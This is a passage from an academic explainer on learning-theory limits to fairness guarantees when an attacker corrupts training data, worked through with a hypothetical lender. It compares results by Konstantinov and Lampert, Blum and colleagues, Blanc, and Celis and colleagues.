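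None of this gives a lender an advance guarantee for whatever hypothesis class it uses. But it does mean that the figures in the table are not predictions for a typical lending model. The theorem does not establish how often populations like Town A and Town B occur.

### Who chooses first

The theorem depends on choosing the hypothesis class first, then the learner, and then the population and the attacker. So the same class is hard for every learner, but the population on which a learner fails depends on the learner.

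No single population makes every learner fail. A learner that ignores its data and always returns classifier A does perfectly in Town A, whatever the attacker does, but fails every time in Town B. A learner that tosses a coin between the two classifiers fails half the time in either town. A lender that already knew which town it was in could choose the right learner, but it would not need the data to do so.

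A certificate for a learning procedure must fix the learner first and then hold for every population and every attacker. Suppose someone offers the lender a learner for this class, with a guarantee that at α = 5% and P0 = 20% its excess gap stays below 16 points except with probability δ. If δ is less than 1/2, the guarantee is false in at least one of the two towns. Konstantinov and Lampert note that a finer analysis might show a higher chance of failure, but one half already rules out the kind of guarantee normally required in learning theory.

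### A limit on information

Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility result applies to any learning procedure, however long it takes. The learner fails because the dataset does not contain the information it needs. Many other impossibility results about learning concern computing time, where the data contain the answer but no fast method can find it.

For the same reason, the limit covers all three usual ways of making a classifier fair: correcting the data before training, adding a fairness constraint during training, and adjusting the finished classifier's decisions afterward. All three use the same corrupted records. A filter that deletes suspicious records at branch 3 cannot determine whether to delete the minority applicants who repaid or the majority applicants who defaulted.

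The attacker in the proof only has to know which town it is in and write one of two fixed records according to a coin toss. It uses none of the additional knowledge or computing power that malicious noise allows it, so restricting its computing power or hiding the learner from it would not remove the limit.

Outside information can help the lender. One record known to be honest from branch 3 or 4 is enough to identify the town, since each of those branches serves only one kind of person. The two branches together serve about one applicant in 19, so a random sample of 56 records known to be honest has a 95% chance of including one from either branch. The lender cannot identify the town even from two million records if 5% of them may be false. The figure of 56 relies on the simplicity of the example, in which the lender has only two possibilities to distinguish.

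### If the attacker chooses which records to alter

Both theorems also hold under nasty noise, the stronger attacker model that Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999). Konstantinov and Lampert left open whether the limits on fairness become worse by more than a constant factor under this model.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains why no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2α under nasty noise. If two possible target classifiers disagree on a share 2α of the population, the attacker can relabel half of the records on which they disagree and make the data look the same whichever target is true. When the disagreement is all on a single input, a deterministic classifier must give one answer for that input, so it may be wrong on the full 2α.

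To apply the same idea to the two towns, suppose branches 3 and 4 together serve 10% of the population instead of 5.3%. The attacker chooses half of the records from those branches and switches both the outcome and the group in each, so that a minority applicant who repaid becomes a majority applicant who defaulted. This alters 5% of the data and makes the towns indistinguishable. The wrong classifier now misjudges 10% of people, and the excess gap is α/(P0·P1), or 31 points when P0 is 20%, compared with 16 points under malicious noise.

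In this version the attacker never changes which branch an applicant visited, so the attacker that Jo and colleagues study, who can flip only outcomes and group labels, could carry out this attack. A lender whose other data fields are all reliable can therefore still face the limit if an attacker can edit these two fields in records of their choice.

This calculation shows that nasty noise can nearly double the unavoidable unfairness, but not that doubling is the worst case. Celis and colleagues partly answer how bad it can get by extending their guarantees to nasty noise. However, they measure fairness as the ratio between the groups' rates instead of the gap, and they assume that the best fair classifier's rate in every group is above a known minimum. Their result therefore does not directly settle whether the unavoidable gap can more than double.

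### What is known for accuracy alone

Blanc and colleagues compare nasty and malicious noise without a fairness requirement. If computing time is unlimited, the two differ little, because under either one, a learner that searches the whole class for the classifier that best fits the data has an error proportional to α.

Blanc and colleagues produced the large difference for efficient learners on a fixed population by building a problem in which the learner must recover a secret string of bits that the training data repeat many times. Under malicious noise, an attacker can add records that contradict the honest ones but cannot remove the honest ones, so the learner can tell that someone has tampered with that bit. A nasty attacker can replace the honest records, so the learner cannot tell that the bit is wrong. They encoded the secret so that a learner can recover it when many bits are missing,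 but not when far fewer are wrong. The nasty attacker's advantage is smaller against learners that ignore contradictory pairs of records. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at some rate, an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below half of that.

This separation has no bearing on Theorems 1 and 2, which already apply to learners with unlimited computing time.

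For learners that have to work for every population, the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent, which raises the question of whether this extends to fairness. Blanc and colleagues prove this near-equivalence by treating a nasty attacker as someone who first removes a share α of the population and then adds false records. Removing people only changes the population, so a learner that works for every population also works for the reduced one. If its error there is τ, its error on the true population is at most about τ(1 − α) + α, since at worst it is wrong about everyone who was removed. Blanc later showed that this extra error cannot be reduced, even for learners that return randomized classifiers.

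This step can add more error for fairness than for accuracy, because the people the attacker removes may all belong to the minority. At α = 5% and P0 = 20%, they would make up a quarter of the minority, and the approval rate among the remaining three quarters could differ from the whole group's rate by up to 25 points. A learner that is fair on the reduced population may therefore still have a large gap on the true one. The equivalence for accuracy carries over to fairness only with an additional error term that depends on the size of the smaller group.

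## Why is the guarantee weaker for fairness than for accuracy?

An error rate is an average over everyone, while a fairness gap compares averages over separate groups. An attacker who controls 1% of the records can shift the measured error rate by at most one percentage point. If the attacker puts all those records into a group that makes up 20% of the population, the attacker's records are nearly 5% of the group's total and can shift its measured approval rate by almost five points.

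### How far false records can move a rate

In a very large dataset under malicious noise, a share α of the records comes from the attacker, and the rest are honest and match the true distribution. If a fixed classifier has true error rate R and error rate b on the attacker's records, its measured error rate is (1 − α)·R + α·b. This differs from R by α·|b − R|. The rate b can be anything from 0 to 1, so the difference is at most α.

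Now take a group with a share r of the population, and let p be the classifier's true approval rate in it. Honest records from this group make up (1 − α)·r of the dataset. The attacker adds false records from the group, which make up a share s of the dataset, and the classifier approves a fraction b of them. The group's measured approval rate is

> ((1 − α)·r·p + s·b) / ((1 − α)·r + s)

This differs from p by |b − p| times s / ((1 − α)·r + s), the false share of the group's records. That share is largest when the attacker puts everything into this one group, so that s = α. Blum and colleagues therefore prove that a group's approval rate can move by at most

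> α / ((1 − α)·r + α)

If the group is the whole population, r is 1 and the formula gives α, the same limit as for the error rate. For smaller groups it gives these limits, in percentage points:

| Group's share of the population | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 16.8 | 51.3 |
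| 1% | 9.1 | 50.3 | 84.0 |

The attacker reaches the full figure only if the classifier approves everyone in the group or no one. If it approves 45% of a group with a 20% share, an attacker with 1% of the records can raise the measured approval rate by 2.6 percentage points or lower it by 2.2.

For equal opportunity, the formula is the same, except that r is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a positive label. In the lender's population, this share is 10% for the minority and 50% for the majority, so at α = 1% the limits are 9.2 and 2.0 points respectively.

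### A certificate for one fixed model

These limits give a certificate for a model that the lender chose without looking at the data, such as one it bought from another company:

> true gap ≤ gap measured on the manipulated data + margin

At α = 1%, with groups of 20% and 80%, the two approval rates can move by 4.8 and 1.2 points. The gap between them can move by at most 4.8 points, because the attacker has to divide the false records between the groups, and the gap moves most when all of them go into the minority. A margin of 6 points, the sum of the two movements, is also safe but larger than necessary. If the measured gap is 10 points, the true gap is at most 14.8, before sampling error.

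Sampling error can be larger than the margin. Konstantinov and Lampert allow for it with an extra term of 2·√(ln(16/δ) / (n·(1 − α)·P0)), where n is the number of records. For a 95% guarantee in this example, the term is 10.8 percentage points with 10,000 records and 1.1 with a million. The term grows as the number of minority records falls, so a small minority weakens the certificate in this way too.

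To use the formula, the lender must know α, or an upper limit on it, and the true share of each group. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating such quantities by having a trusted authority verify a small random part of the dataset, or by running another survey. If the authority checks 299 randomly chosen records and finds none false, the lender can be 95% confident that α is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

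The lender can't take the group shares from the manipulated data. In the earlier example, an attacker overwrote 50 of 1,000 records with invented minority applicants whom the classifier approves, which cut the measured gap from 15 points to 3.5. With the true minority share of 20%, the margin at α = 5% is 20.8 points, and the certificate correctly bounds the true gap at 24.3 points. But the minority makes up 24% of the manipulated data, and using that share in the formula gives a margin of only 18 points, which is too small.

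A step in Konstantinov and Lampert's proof avoids this problem by bounding the difference between a group's measured rate and the rate among its honest records. The difference is at most the number of false records in the group divided by the total number of the group's records in the dataset. The lender can count that total, so in the example it gets a bound of 50/240, or 20.8 percentage points again, without knowing the true shares.

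A lender that does know the true shares can get a tighter bound. Among the 950 untouched records, about 190 should belong to the minority. The dataset has 240 minority records, so all 50 false records must be among them, and the majority's measured rate of 60% is correct. If the classifier approves all 50 false applicants, the true minority rate is 45%. If it approves none of them, the rate is 71%. The gap is therefore at most 15 points, which is also the true gap.

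This calculation assumes that the attacker controls a random set of records. Under nasty noise, the attacker chooses the records, and could replace refused minority applicants with approved ones without changing the group's size. At α = 5%, this can move the minority's approval rate by α/r, or 25 percentage points.

### When the model comes from the same data

A lender usually trains its own model, and the attacker can influence which model it ends up with. The margin for false records does not change, because it is the same for every classifier. The allowance for sampling error must grow, because a learner that searches many classifiers may find one that looks fair on this dataset only by luck.

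How much it grows depends on the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, written d, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of cases it can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With a million records and the other numbers as before, Konstantinov and Lampert's allowance for sampling error is then 60 points. Reducing it to one point would take about six billion records. The constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, so a lender with a million records is probably far safer than the 60-point allowance implies, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

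In ordinary machine learning, a developer avoids this problem by testing the model on records held back from training. This is less safe when an attacker can see the whole dataset, because the attacker can design false training records based on the held-back ones, and the trained model may then depend on both.

### Learners that come close to the limit

Kearns and Li showed that simple learners do about as well as possible when accuracy is the only goal. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that a learner can pick any classifier from a finite class that approximately fits the data and still tolerate a rate of malicious noise proportional to its target error. This matches the limit on accuracy described earlier, up to a constant factor.

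Konstantinov and Lampert prove similar results for fairness. Their Theorems 5 and 6 cover a learner that returns the classifier with the lowest combined score on the manipulated data, meaning its error rate plus λ times its gap. The learner makes no attempt to find or remove false records, and doesn't need to know α or the group shares. With enough data, its true score exceeds the best score in the class by at most

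> 3α + 2λ·Δ, where Δ = 2α / (P0/3 + α)

This is the demographic parity version. For equal opportunity, P10 (the share of the population that is in the minority and has a positive label) replaces P0. Both results hold for every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension.

Suppose the best score available to the lender is 0.26, as in the opening example with λ = 1. With P0 = 20%, the guarantee allows a score of up to 0.32 at α = 0.1% and up to 0.81 at α = 1%. Approving everyone scores 0.40 and needs no data, so the guaranteed score is better than that only if α is below about 0.23%.

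Theorems 7 and 8 bound the error and the gap separately. They assume that the class contains a classifier h* that is best on both, which is often false for demographic parity. The learner makes two lists from the manipulated data: classifiers whose measured error is close to the lowest, and classifiers whose measured gap is close to the smallest. It returns any classifier that appears on both lists. To decide what counts as close, it needs to know α and P0, or P10 for equal opportunity. With enough data, its classifier has

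The error rate is at most 6α above that of h*, and the demographic parity gap is at most 4Δ above that of h*.

The proof first compares the manipulated data with the honest records in it, as in the certificate above. It then compares those honest records with the true distribution. This second comparison requires that the attacker's records were chosen at random, because otherwise the remaining ones might not be a representative sample. Finally, the proof extends both comparisons to every classifier in the class at once.

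The factor of four comes from how the learner chooses a classifier. Let m be the largest possible difference between a classifier's measured error and its true error. The measured error of h* may be m too high and another classifier's may be m too low, so the learner must list every classifier within 2m of the lowest measured error to be sure of including h*. The lowest measured error is at most m above the true error of h*, and the classifier that the learner returns may have a true error m above its measured error. Adding the 2m gives a total of 4m. The proof uses m = 1.5α for the error rate, which gives 6α, and m = Δ for the gap.

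Theorem 9, which concerns equal opportunity, needs less data than the earlier theorems, but it assumes a finite hypothesis class containing a classifier that makes no mistakes. The learner looks for a classifier that has a measured error of at most 1.5α and refuses only a small share of the people with positive labels in each group. A perfect classifier refuses none of these people in honest data, so any refusals must come from false records. Confirming that a rate is close to zero takes fewer records than estimating a rate near one half with the same precision. If α is reduced tenfold, bringing sampling error down in proportion requires about ten times as much data under Theorem 9, compared with about a hundred times as much under the earlier theorems.

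For example, suppose the class has 1,000 classifiers, P10 is 10% and α is 0.1%. With about 340,000 records, Theorem 9 guarantees with 95% probability that the error rate is at most 0.6% and the equal opportunity gap at most 23 points. In this case the limit on the error rate implies a tighter limit on the gap. Even if every mistake were the refusal of a minority applicant who would repay, the classifier would refuse at most 6% of those applicants, so the gap is at most 6 points, which is still ten times the limit on the error rate.

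### Optimal in theory, empty in practice

These guarantees are optimal in order. For small α, the excess error grows in proportion to α and the excess gap in proportion to α/P0, and the impossibility results in Theorems 1 and 2 grow in the same way. No learner can improve on these guarantees for all hypothesis classes by more than a constant factor. But the constant can decide whether a guarantee is any use. For demographic parity with a minority share of 20% and unlimited data, the formulas give:

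| α | Excess error, at most | Excess gap, at most | Excess gap that no learner can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06 points | 1.2 points | 0.03 points |
| 0.1% | 0.6 points | 11.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.5% | 3 points | 56 points | 1.6 points |
| 1% | 6 points | 104 points | 3.2 points |

A gap can never exceed 100 points, so the bound in the last row gives no information about fairness, even though the same theorem still limits the excess error to 6 points. In general, the bound on the gap is below 100 points only if α is less than P0/21. This threshold is 0.24% for a minority share of 5%, 0.95% for a share of 20%, and 2.4% even for two groups of equal size. Most of the attacks described earlier used an α of about 9%. To guarantee an excess gap below 5 points with a 20% minority, α must be under about 0.04%, or one false record in 2,400.

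Much of this weakness comes from simplifications in the proof. The proof allows for the attacker getting 50% more records than expected and for the dataset having only half the expected number of honest minority records. It also replaces 1 − α with one half, although 1 − α is close to 1 when α is small. At α = 1% and P0 = 20%, these steps raise the margin for a single classifier from 4.8 to 26 points. With unlimited data and exact margins, the same argument would limit the excess error to 4 points and the excess gap to 19 points, which is a weak limit but still informative.

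The 104 points are therefore not a prediction. At an α of 0.1%, the best possible learner's worst-case excess gap is between 0.3 and 11.8 points, a range that spans a factor of about 38. For accuracy, researchers know the constants much more precisely. For example, Blanc showed that under nasty noise, learners returning randomized classifiers can achieve an error of 1.5α, and that no learner can do better if it has to work for every population.

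The fixed-model certificate and the learner's guarantee also bound different quantities. The certificate bounds the gap itself. After training, a lender can calculate this bound by adding one margin and the larger allowance for sampling error to the measured gap. This doesn't require a classifier that is best on both measures, but the lender finds out only afterward whether the result is acceptable. A learner's guarantee establishes in advance that the result will be close to the best available, but it requires four margins instead of one.

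### Unfairness that an accuracy check cannot find

In Theorems 1 and 2, the attacker makes the classifier both less accurate and less fair, so a lender might detect the damage by checking accuracy on reliable data. Theorems 3 and 4 show that this check can fail for some hypothesis classes. For any learner the lender uses, there is a population and an attacker that make the learner return, at least half the time, a classifier that is as accurate as any in the class but less fair than another one. For demographic parity, the excess gap is at least α/(2·P0), or 100 points if that is smaller. At α = 5% and P0 = 20%, this is 12.5 points. The proof gives a slightly higher figure of 16 points, as in Theorem 1.

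The equal opportunity proof shows how this can happen. Once again the lender sees only which branch an applicant visited, and cannot tell which of two towns it is in. Each town has 1,900 people, and the class contains two classifiers:

| Branch | Applicants in Town A | Applicants in Town B | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 majority, all would repay | The same | Approve | Approve |
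| 2 | 140 minority, all would repay | The same | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | 50 minority, all would repay | 50 majority, all would repay | Approve | Refuse |
| 4 | 50 majority, all would repay | 50 minority, all would repay | Refuse | Approve |
| 5 | 760 minority, all would default | The same | Refuse | Refuse |

Each classifier wrongly refuses 50 people in either town, so its error rate is 2.6% in both. In Town A, classifier A refuses 50 of the 950 majority applicants who would repay, which gives an equal opportunity gap of 5.3 points. Classifier B refuses 50 of the 190 minority applicants who would repay, which gives a gap of 26.3 points. In Town B, classifier A has the 26.3-point gap and classifier B has the 5.3-point gap.

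An attacker who controls 5% of the records adds about 50 false ones at each of branches 3 and 4. Each false record describes an applicant who repaid and belongs to the group that visits that branch in the other town. Each branch then has equal numbers of minority and majority applicants in the data, whichever town the lender is in. Both classifiers have a measured gap of 15.8 points, and the lender cannot tell which one is fairer. Whatever learner the lender uses, in at least one town it has at least a one-half chance of picking the classifier whose true gap is 21 points larger.

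In Theorem 4, this excess is α / (2·(1 − α)·P10) multiplied by 1 − P10/P11, where P11 is the majority's counterpart of P10, and it cannot exceed 1 − P10/P11. The second factor appears because even the fairer classifier wrongly refuses 50 people. If both groups had equally many members who would repay, refusing 50 from either group would produce the same gap, so this construction would show no excess. Konstantinov and Lampert think the factor comes from their method of proof and isn't a real limit on the attacker, but they have no construction that avoids it.

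A classifier can be as accurate as any in its class and still make mistakes. Here, a classifier that approved everyone at branches 1 to 4 would make no mistakes and have no gap, but the class does not contain it. The theorems therefore don't show that an attacker can make a perfectly accurate classifier unfair. Under equal opportunity, a perfectly accurate classifier can't be unfair, because it approves everyone with a positive label.

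*Adversarial Bias* concludes from its experiments that developers should monitor fairness as well as accuracy. In the two towns, monitoring fairness on the manipulated data would not help, since both classifiers have the same measured gap. Even if the lender later learned which applicants would have repaid, it would find 50 wrongful refusals with either classifier. To tell the classifiers apart, it would need to know which group those 50 people belong to. Konstantinov and Lampert are especially concerned about systems that, for privacy reasons, do not collect group membership when they make decisions, because such unfairness could go unnoticed for a long time.

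## Does the limit depend on the fairness measure, and do randomised decisions help?

Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility results apply to learners that must return one classifier from a fixed class of classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Blum and colleagues let the learner randomise its decisions, and find that the damage an attacker can do then depends heavily on the fairness measure. Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is of the same order as with no fairness requirement. Under equalized odds, an attacker who controls a small share of the training data can sometimes make the learner misclassify about half of all cases.

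They also set the problem up differently. Their learner returns the most accurate classifier that treats the two groups exactly equally on the manipulated data. They compare this classifier's accuracy on the true distribution with that of h*, the most accurate classifier in the class that is exactly fair on that distribution. They assume that h* exists, that data are unlimited and that the classifier may use group membership.

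### Deciding some cases by coin flip

The randomized classifier starts from an ordinary classifier h and two numbers between 0 and 1, p and q:

> With probability 1 − p, follow h. With probability p, ignore h and approve with probability q.

The learner can choose a different h, p and q for each group. If it sets p = 10% and q = 0 for the majority, it refuses a random tenth of the majority applicants whom h would approve. Blum and colleagues write PQ(H) for the set of classifiers the learner can build this way from a hypothesis class H.

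Randomised decisions make exact equality easier to reach, even on clean data. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows this with a small example, scaled here to 800 loan applicants. The 400 majority applicants all look alike to the lender, and 300 of them would repay. Of the 400 minority applicants, 200 belong to a type that repays half the time and 200 to a type that never repays. A deterministic classifier must approve all of the majority or none, so it can satisfy demographic parity only by approving everyone or refusing everyone. Either choice misjudges 400 people. A randomised classifier can approve a random half of the majority and the minority applicants of the type that repays half the time, which misjudges 300 people on average.

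### Six measures, three sizes of loss

Blum and colleagues work out how much accuracy an attacker with corruption rate α can cost the learner under each measure:

| Measure | What must hold | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Order α |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among those who would repay | Order √α |
| Equalized odds | The same, and also among those who would default | Constant |
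| Predictive parity | Among those approved, equal shares who would repay | Constant |
| Calibration | In each group, 70% of those given a score of 70% would repay, and so on | Order α |
| Parity calibration | Calibration, and each score goes to an equal share of each group | Constant |

"Order α" means at most a fixed multiple of α. "Constant" means that however small α is, the loss is large on some population. Since α is below 1, √α is larger than α. For example, if α is 0.01%, √α is 1%.

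An example shows how three of these measures differ. A lender has 1,000 records and α is 5%, so about 950 records are honest. Of these, 190 are from minority applicants and 760 are from majority applicants, and half of each group would repay. The class contains a perfect classifier, which approves the half of each group that would repay and is fair by all three measures.

### Demographic parity

Suppose the attacker invents 50 minority applicants whom the perfect classifier approves. On the resulting data, it approves 145 of 240 minority applicants (60.4%) but 50% of the majority, so the learner is not allowed to return it unchanged. The repair that loses the least accuracy is to refuse 17.2% of the approved minority applicants at random, which brings the measured minority approval rate back to 50%. In the true population, this wrongly refuses 1.7% of all applicants.

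The loss stays small even for a small group, because the repair changes decisions only within that group. The earlier limit on how far false records can move a group's approval rate, α/((1 − α)r + α), is large when the group's share r is small. But the fraction of all decisions that the repair changes is at most r times that limit, which is always less than α/(1 − α). Blum and colleagues add the bounds for the two groups to get a limit of 2α/(1 − α) on the loss, or 10.5 points at α = 5%.

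This proof shows only that PQ(H) contains a classifier that is this accurate and looks fair. The learner may return a different one that makes fewer mistakes on the manipulated data. A short calculation shows that this can reduce accuracy by at most another α/(1 − α), so the total loss is still of order α.

### Equal opportunity

Under equal opportunity, the attacker adds 50 minority applicants who look exactly like defaulters but whose records show that they repaid. The data now contain 145 minority applicants who repaid, and the perfect classifier approves only 95 of them (65.5%), compared with 100% for the majority. The learner has two ways to restore equality:

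- It can approve every minority applicant, which misjudges the 95 real defaulters, or 10% of the honest records.
- It can refuse 34.5% of the majority applicants who would repay, which misjudges 13.8%.

Mixing the two is no better than the first, so the attack costs at least 10 points of accuracy.

The first repair loses more accuracy when the minority is large, and the second loses more when it is small. The attacker does the most damage when the two losses are similar, which happens when the minority's share of the population is about √α. Blum and colleagues use such a population to prove their lower bound. At α = 1%, the minority is 10% of the population and the loss is at least 5 points. At α = 0.01%, the minority is 1% and the loss is at least half a point, or 50 times α. The bound holds for any learner that satisfies the constraint, whatever classifiers it may use.

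The matching upper bound uses the same two repairs. If the minority's share is below about √α, the learner changes only minority decisions, which lowers accuracy by at most that share. If both groups are larger, false records can shift their measured rates only by an amount of order √α, and one of the repairs lowers accuracy by about that much. The proof assumes that people with positive labels are not too rare in either group, and the bound becomes a larger multiple of √α as they become rarer.

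### Measures that tie one group's accuracy to the other's

For predictive parity and equalized odds, the attacker can make a small group's outcomes impossible to predict from the data, and the constraint then makes the classifier inaccurate for everyone else. Suppose there are 10,000 records and α is 1%. Of the 9,900 honest records, 100 are from minority applicants and 9,800 are from majority applicants, and half of each group repaid. The attacker uses its 100 records to copy every minority applicant with the opposite outcome, so each one now appears once as having repaid and once as having defaulted.

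Exactly half of the approved minority applicants have records showing repayment, whichever applicants the classifier approves. Predictive parity then requires that half of the approved majority applicants be people who would repay. If the classifier approves k majority applicants who would repay and k who would default, it makes k mistakes among those it approves and 4,900 − k among those it refuses. The total is 4,900 for every k, so it misjudges half of the majority. The learner can't avoid these errors by refusing the whole minority, because the definition of predictive parity requires some approvals in each group.

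Equalized odds fails in a similar way. The minority records marked "repaid" and "defaulted" describe the same people, so any classifier approves the two sets at the same rate. To satisfy equalized odds, it must then approve majority applicants at that rate whether or not they would repay, which again misjudges half of them. Randomizing doesn't help, because even a randomized classifier can't separate identical applicants.

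Blum and colleagues note informally that the same weakness affects minimax fairness, which aims to minimise the worst-off group's error rate. An attacker can always drive up the error rate of a group of size about α.

These constant losses occur only if the minority is no larger than the attacker's share of the data. For the lender with a 20% minority, the attacker would need a sixth of the dataset to copy every minority record. But copying only some of them still lowers accuracy substantially. With 5% of the records, the attacker can copy 25 minority applicants who repaid and 25 who defaulted, giving each copy the opposite outcome. The perfect classifier then appears to approve 79.2% of the minority applicants who repaid and 20.8% of those who defaulted. To match those rates in the majority, the learner has to decide 42% of majority cases by a fair coin flip. This lowers accuracy by 16.7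 points, compared with 10 in the equal opportunity attack and 1.7 in the demographic parity attack.

### Calibration

A calibrated model returns a score instead of a decision, and its scores match the observed frequencies. In practice, the model sorts people into bins that share a score. Suppose 100 minority applicants have a score of 90%, and 90 of them repaid. If the attacker adds 20 false defaulters who look the same to the model, the bin's repayment rate falls to 75%. The learner can lower the bin's score to 75% for minority applicants and leave the majority's scores unchanged, because calibration doesn't require the two groups to have the same scores.

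Each bin's score changes by at most the share of false records in it, so the average change across everyone is of order α. This argument requires that the learner can change the bins after the attack.

Blum and colleagues introduced parity calibration to see what happens when one group's scores again constrain the other's. If the attacker erases the signal for a minority whose share of the data is about α, a calibrated model must give everyone in that group a score of 50%. Parity calibration then requires it to give everyone in the majority 50% as well. They say this measure needs further study before anyone uses it in sensitive settings.

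### Equal in the data, unequal in the population

These results limit how much accuracy the learner loses, but they do not certify that its classifier is fair, because the learner enforces the fairness constraint on the manipulated data. In the demographic parity example, the learner closes the measured gap by refusing 17.2% of the minority applicants it would otherwise approve. The true approval rates are then 41.4% for the minority and 50% for the majority. The perfect classifier had no true gap, so correcting for the false gap in the manipulated data created a real one of 8.6 points.

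Only the margin for a fixed model from the previous section limits the true gap, and it is 20.8 points for this α and minority share. This margin grows as the minority shrinks, even though the accuracy loss under demographic parity does not.

A small loss of overall accuracy can also hide severe harm to a minority. If the minority is 1% of the population, the lender could decide every minority case by flipping a fair coin and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can stay optimal even when the attacker has almost entirely obscured the signal in the minority's data.

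True fairness on its own is easy to guarantee with PQ(H). If p is 1 and q is the same for both groups, every applicant has the same chance of approval, so the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps are zero whatever the attacker does. But this is as useless a lending policy as approving everyone.

### How the two theories fit together

The excess error that Konstantinov and Lampert show to be unavoidable is never more than α/(1 − α), but the unfairness in their results can be large even when α is small. Blum and colleagues overstate this error when they describe the work as showing a constant loss of accuracy for learners that must choose from the original class.

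Their wording may have caused the confusion. They write that the attacker can force "a constant increase in the loss" when the minority is small compared with α. In that case the increase is 2·P0·P1. More data will not reduce it, but it is no larger than α/(1 − α).

In the problem that Blum and colleagues study, a learner that may not randomise can suffer a constant loss. Suppose a class contains only a perfect, fair classifier and one that approves everyone. A single false record can make the perfect classifier's measured rates differ slightly, and a learner that requires exact equality then has to approve everyone. With PQ(H), the learner can remove the difference by randomising a small share of its decisions. Another remedy is to allow a small measured gap, as Konstantinov and Lampert's learner does.

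This also explains why the later paper has a worse rate for equal opportunity, √α, which comes from requiring exact equality on the manipulated data. In the paper's hard example with α = 0.01%, that requirement lowers accuracy by at least half a percentage point. Konstantinov and Lampert's more tolerant learner would lose at most 0.06 points, but its guarantee allows a true fairness gap of up to 45 points.

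### What randomizing gains when only accuracy matters

Without a fairness requirement, randomizing can halve the worst-case error. Blanc proved that under malicious noise, it lowers the smallest error a learner can guarantee from α/(1 − α) to half that, or from 5.3% to 2.6% at α = 5%. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had reduced the error only to six sevenths of the deterministic limit, and asked whether a learner could achieve half that limit with a reasonable amount of data. Under nasty noise, the optimal error falls from 1.5α to α if the learner knows how inputs are distributed in the population.

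In the two towns from the impossibility proof, randomizing can halve the worst-case unfairness as well as the error, although Blanc's theorems cover only error. In the version where the better classifier has no gap, a deterministic learner that picks wrongly misjudges 5.3% of people and has a gap of 16 points. A classifier that tosses a fresh coin for each applicant at the two disputed branches misjudges 2.6% and has a gap of 8 points in either town.

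Blanc proved that choosing at random among the classifiers in the class is not enough to reach the optimal error, and instead uses majority votes of up to seven classifiers as building blocks.

Blanc also linked robustness to multiaccuracy, a fairness condition that can require a model's average prediction for each group to be close to the average label in that group. Blanc proved that, when attackers can only falsify labels and must decide how before seeing the sample, a randomized classifier has near-optimal error exactly when it is multiaccurate for the hypothesis class. However, this condition uses the falsified labels, and it is looser for smaller groups.

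### Objections to deciding cases by lot

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, collect several objections to randomizing decisions for group fairness. Randomizing wastes information the decision-maker already has. It is unfair within a group, because the people whose cases are decided by lottery are unlucky and not necessarily harder to judge. It can also leave one group worse off and nobody better off. This last objection applies to the equalized odds example, where the lender decides 42% of majority cases by coin flip and no minority applicant gains anything. They propose collecting more information about people who are hard to classify, which gave lower error rates than randomizing in their experiments, but they did not test it on manipulated data.

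Randomised decisions also create a practical problem, according to Agarwal and Deshpande, because a person who applies twice may get two different answers. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which studies applicants who game a classifier, accepts that treating people in the same situation differently raises valid questions about fairness. It argues that a deterministic classifier would not be perfect either, and that a lender can publish the odds it uses.

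A lender may be able to avoid contradictory answers without losing much accuracy. Blanc shows that if no single input is common in the population, the learner can make its random choices once, in advance, and get a deterministic classifier with nearly the same error. An applicant who returned with the same details would then get the same answer, but two nearly identical applicants could still get different ones.

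## What can be guaranteed if only the recorded group membership is falsified?

A lender may trust its records of who repaid but not its records of race or sex. If an attacker falsifies the recorded group in a fraction α of the records, Celis and colleagues prove that a learner can still guarantee a minimum level of fairness, provided that the best fair classifier approves enough people in every group. The guarantee weakens quickly as α grows. If the smaller group is 20% of the population and half its members get loans, the result no longer guarantees any fairness once α reaches 1%.

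### A ratio instead of a gap

Celis and colleagues divide the lowest group's approval rate by the highest group's, instead of subtracting one from the other. In the lender's table the rates are 45% and 60%, so the ratio is 0.75. Equal rates give a ratio of 1. The lender sets a minimum ratio, τ (tau), commonly 0.8 after the "80% rule" in US employment regulation.

The classifier in the table fails that test, but an attacker who can alter 1% of the 1,000 records can hide the failure. If the attacker relabels ten approved majority applicants as minority members, the measured approval rates become 100 of 210 (47.6%) for the minority and 470 of 790 (59.5%) for the majority, and the ratio rises to 0.80.

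When approvals are rare, the ratio of the groups' approval rates is much easier to distort than the gap between them. Suppose two groups have 500 people each, and the classifier approves 20 people in one and nobody in the other. The true ratio is 0. An attacker who falsifies 1% of the records can relabel ten of the approved people as members of the other group, which raises the measured ratio to 0.96. The gap changes much less, from 4 percentage points to 0.1. The attacker can also make a fair classifier look unfair. If the classifier approves ten people in each group, relabeling all ten from one group cuts the measured ratio from 1 to 0.

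### The error-tolerant program

The learner that Celis and colleagues propose picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the falsified data, among those that meet two conditions. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, these are:

The measured ratio is at least τ · ((λ − α)/(λ + α))², and in each group, approved members make up at least λ − α of all records.

The constant λ here, unlike the λ in the combined score described earlier, comes from an assumption about h*, the most accurate classifier in the class whose true ratio is at least τ. The lender must know a λ such that the people h* approves in each group make up at least a share λ of the whole population. For example, if the minority is 20% of the population and h* approves at least half of each group, the lender can use λ = 0.1.

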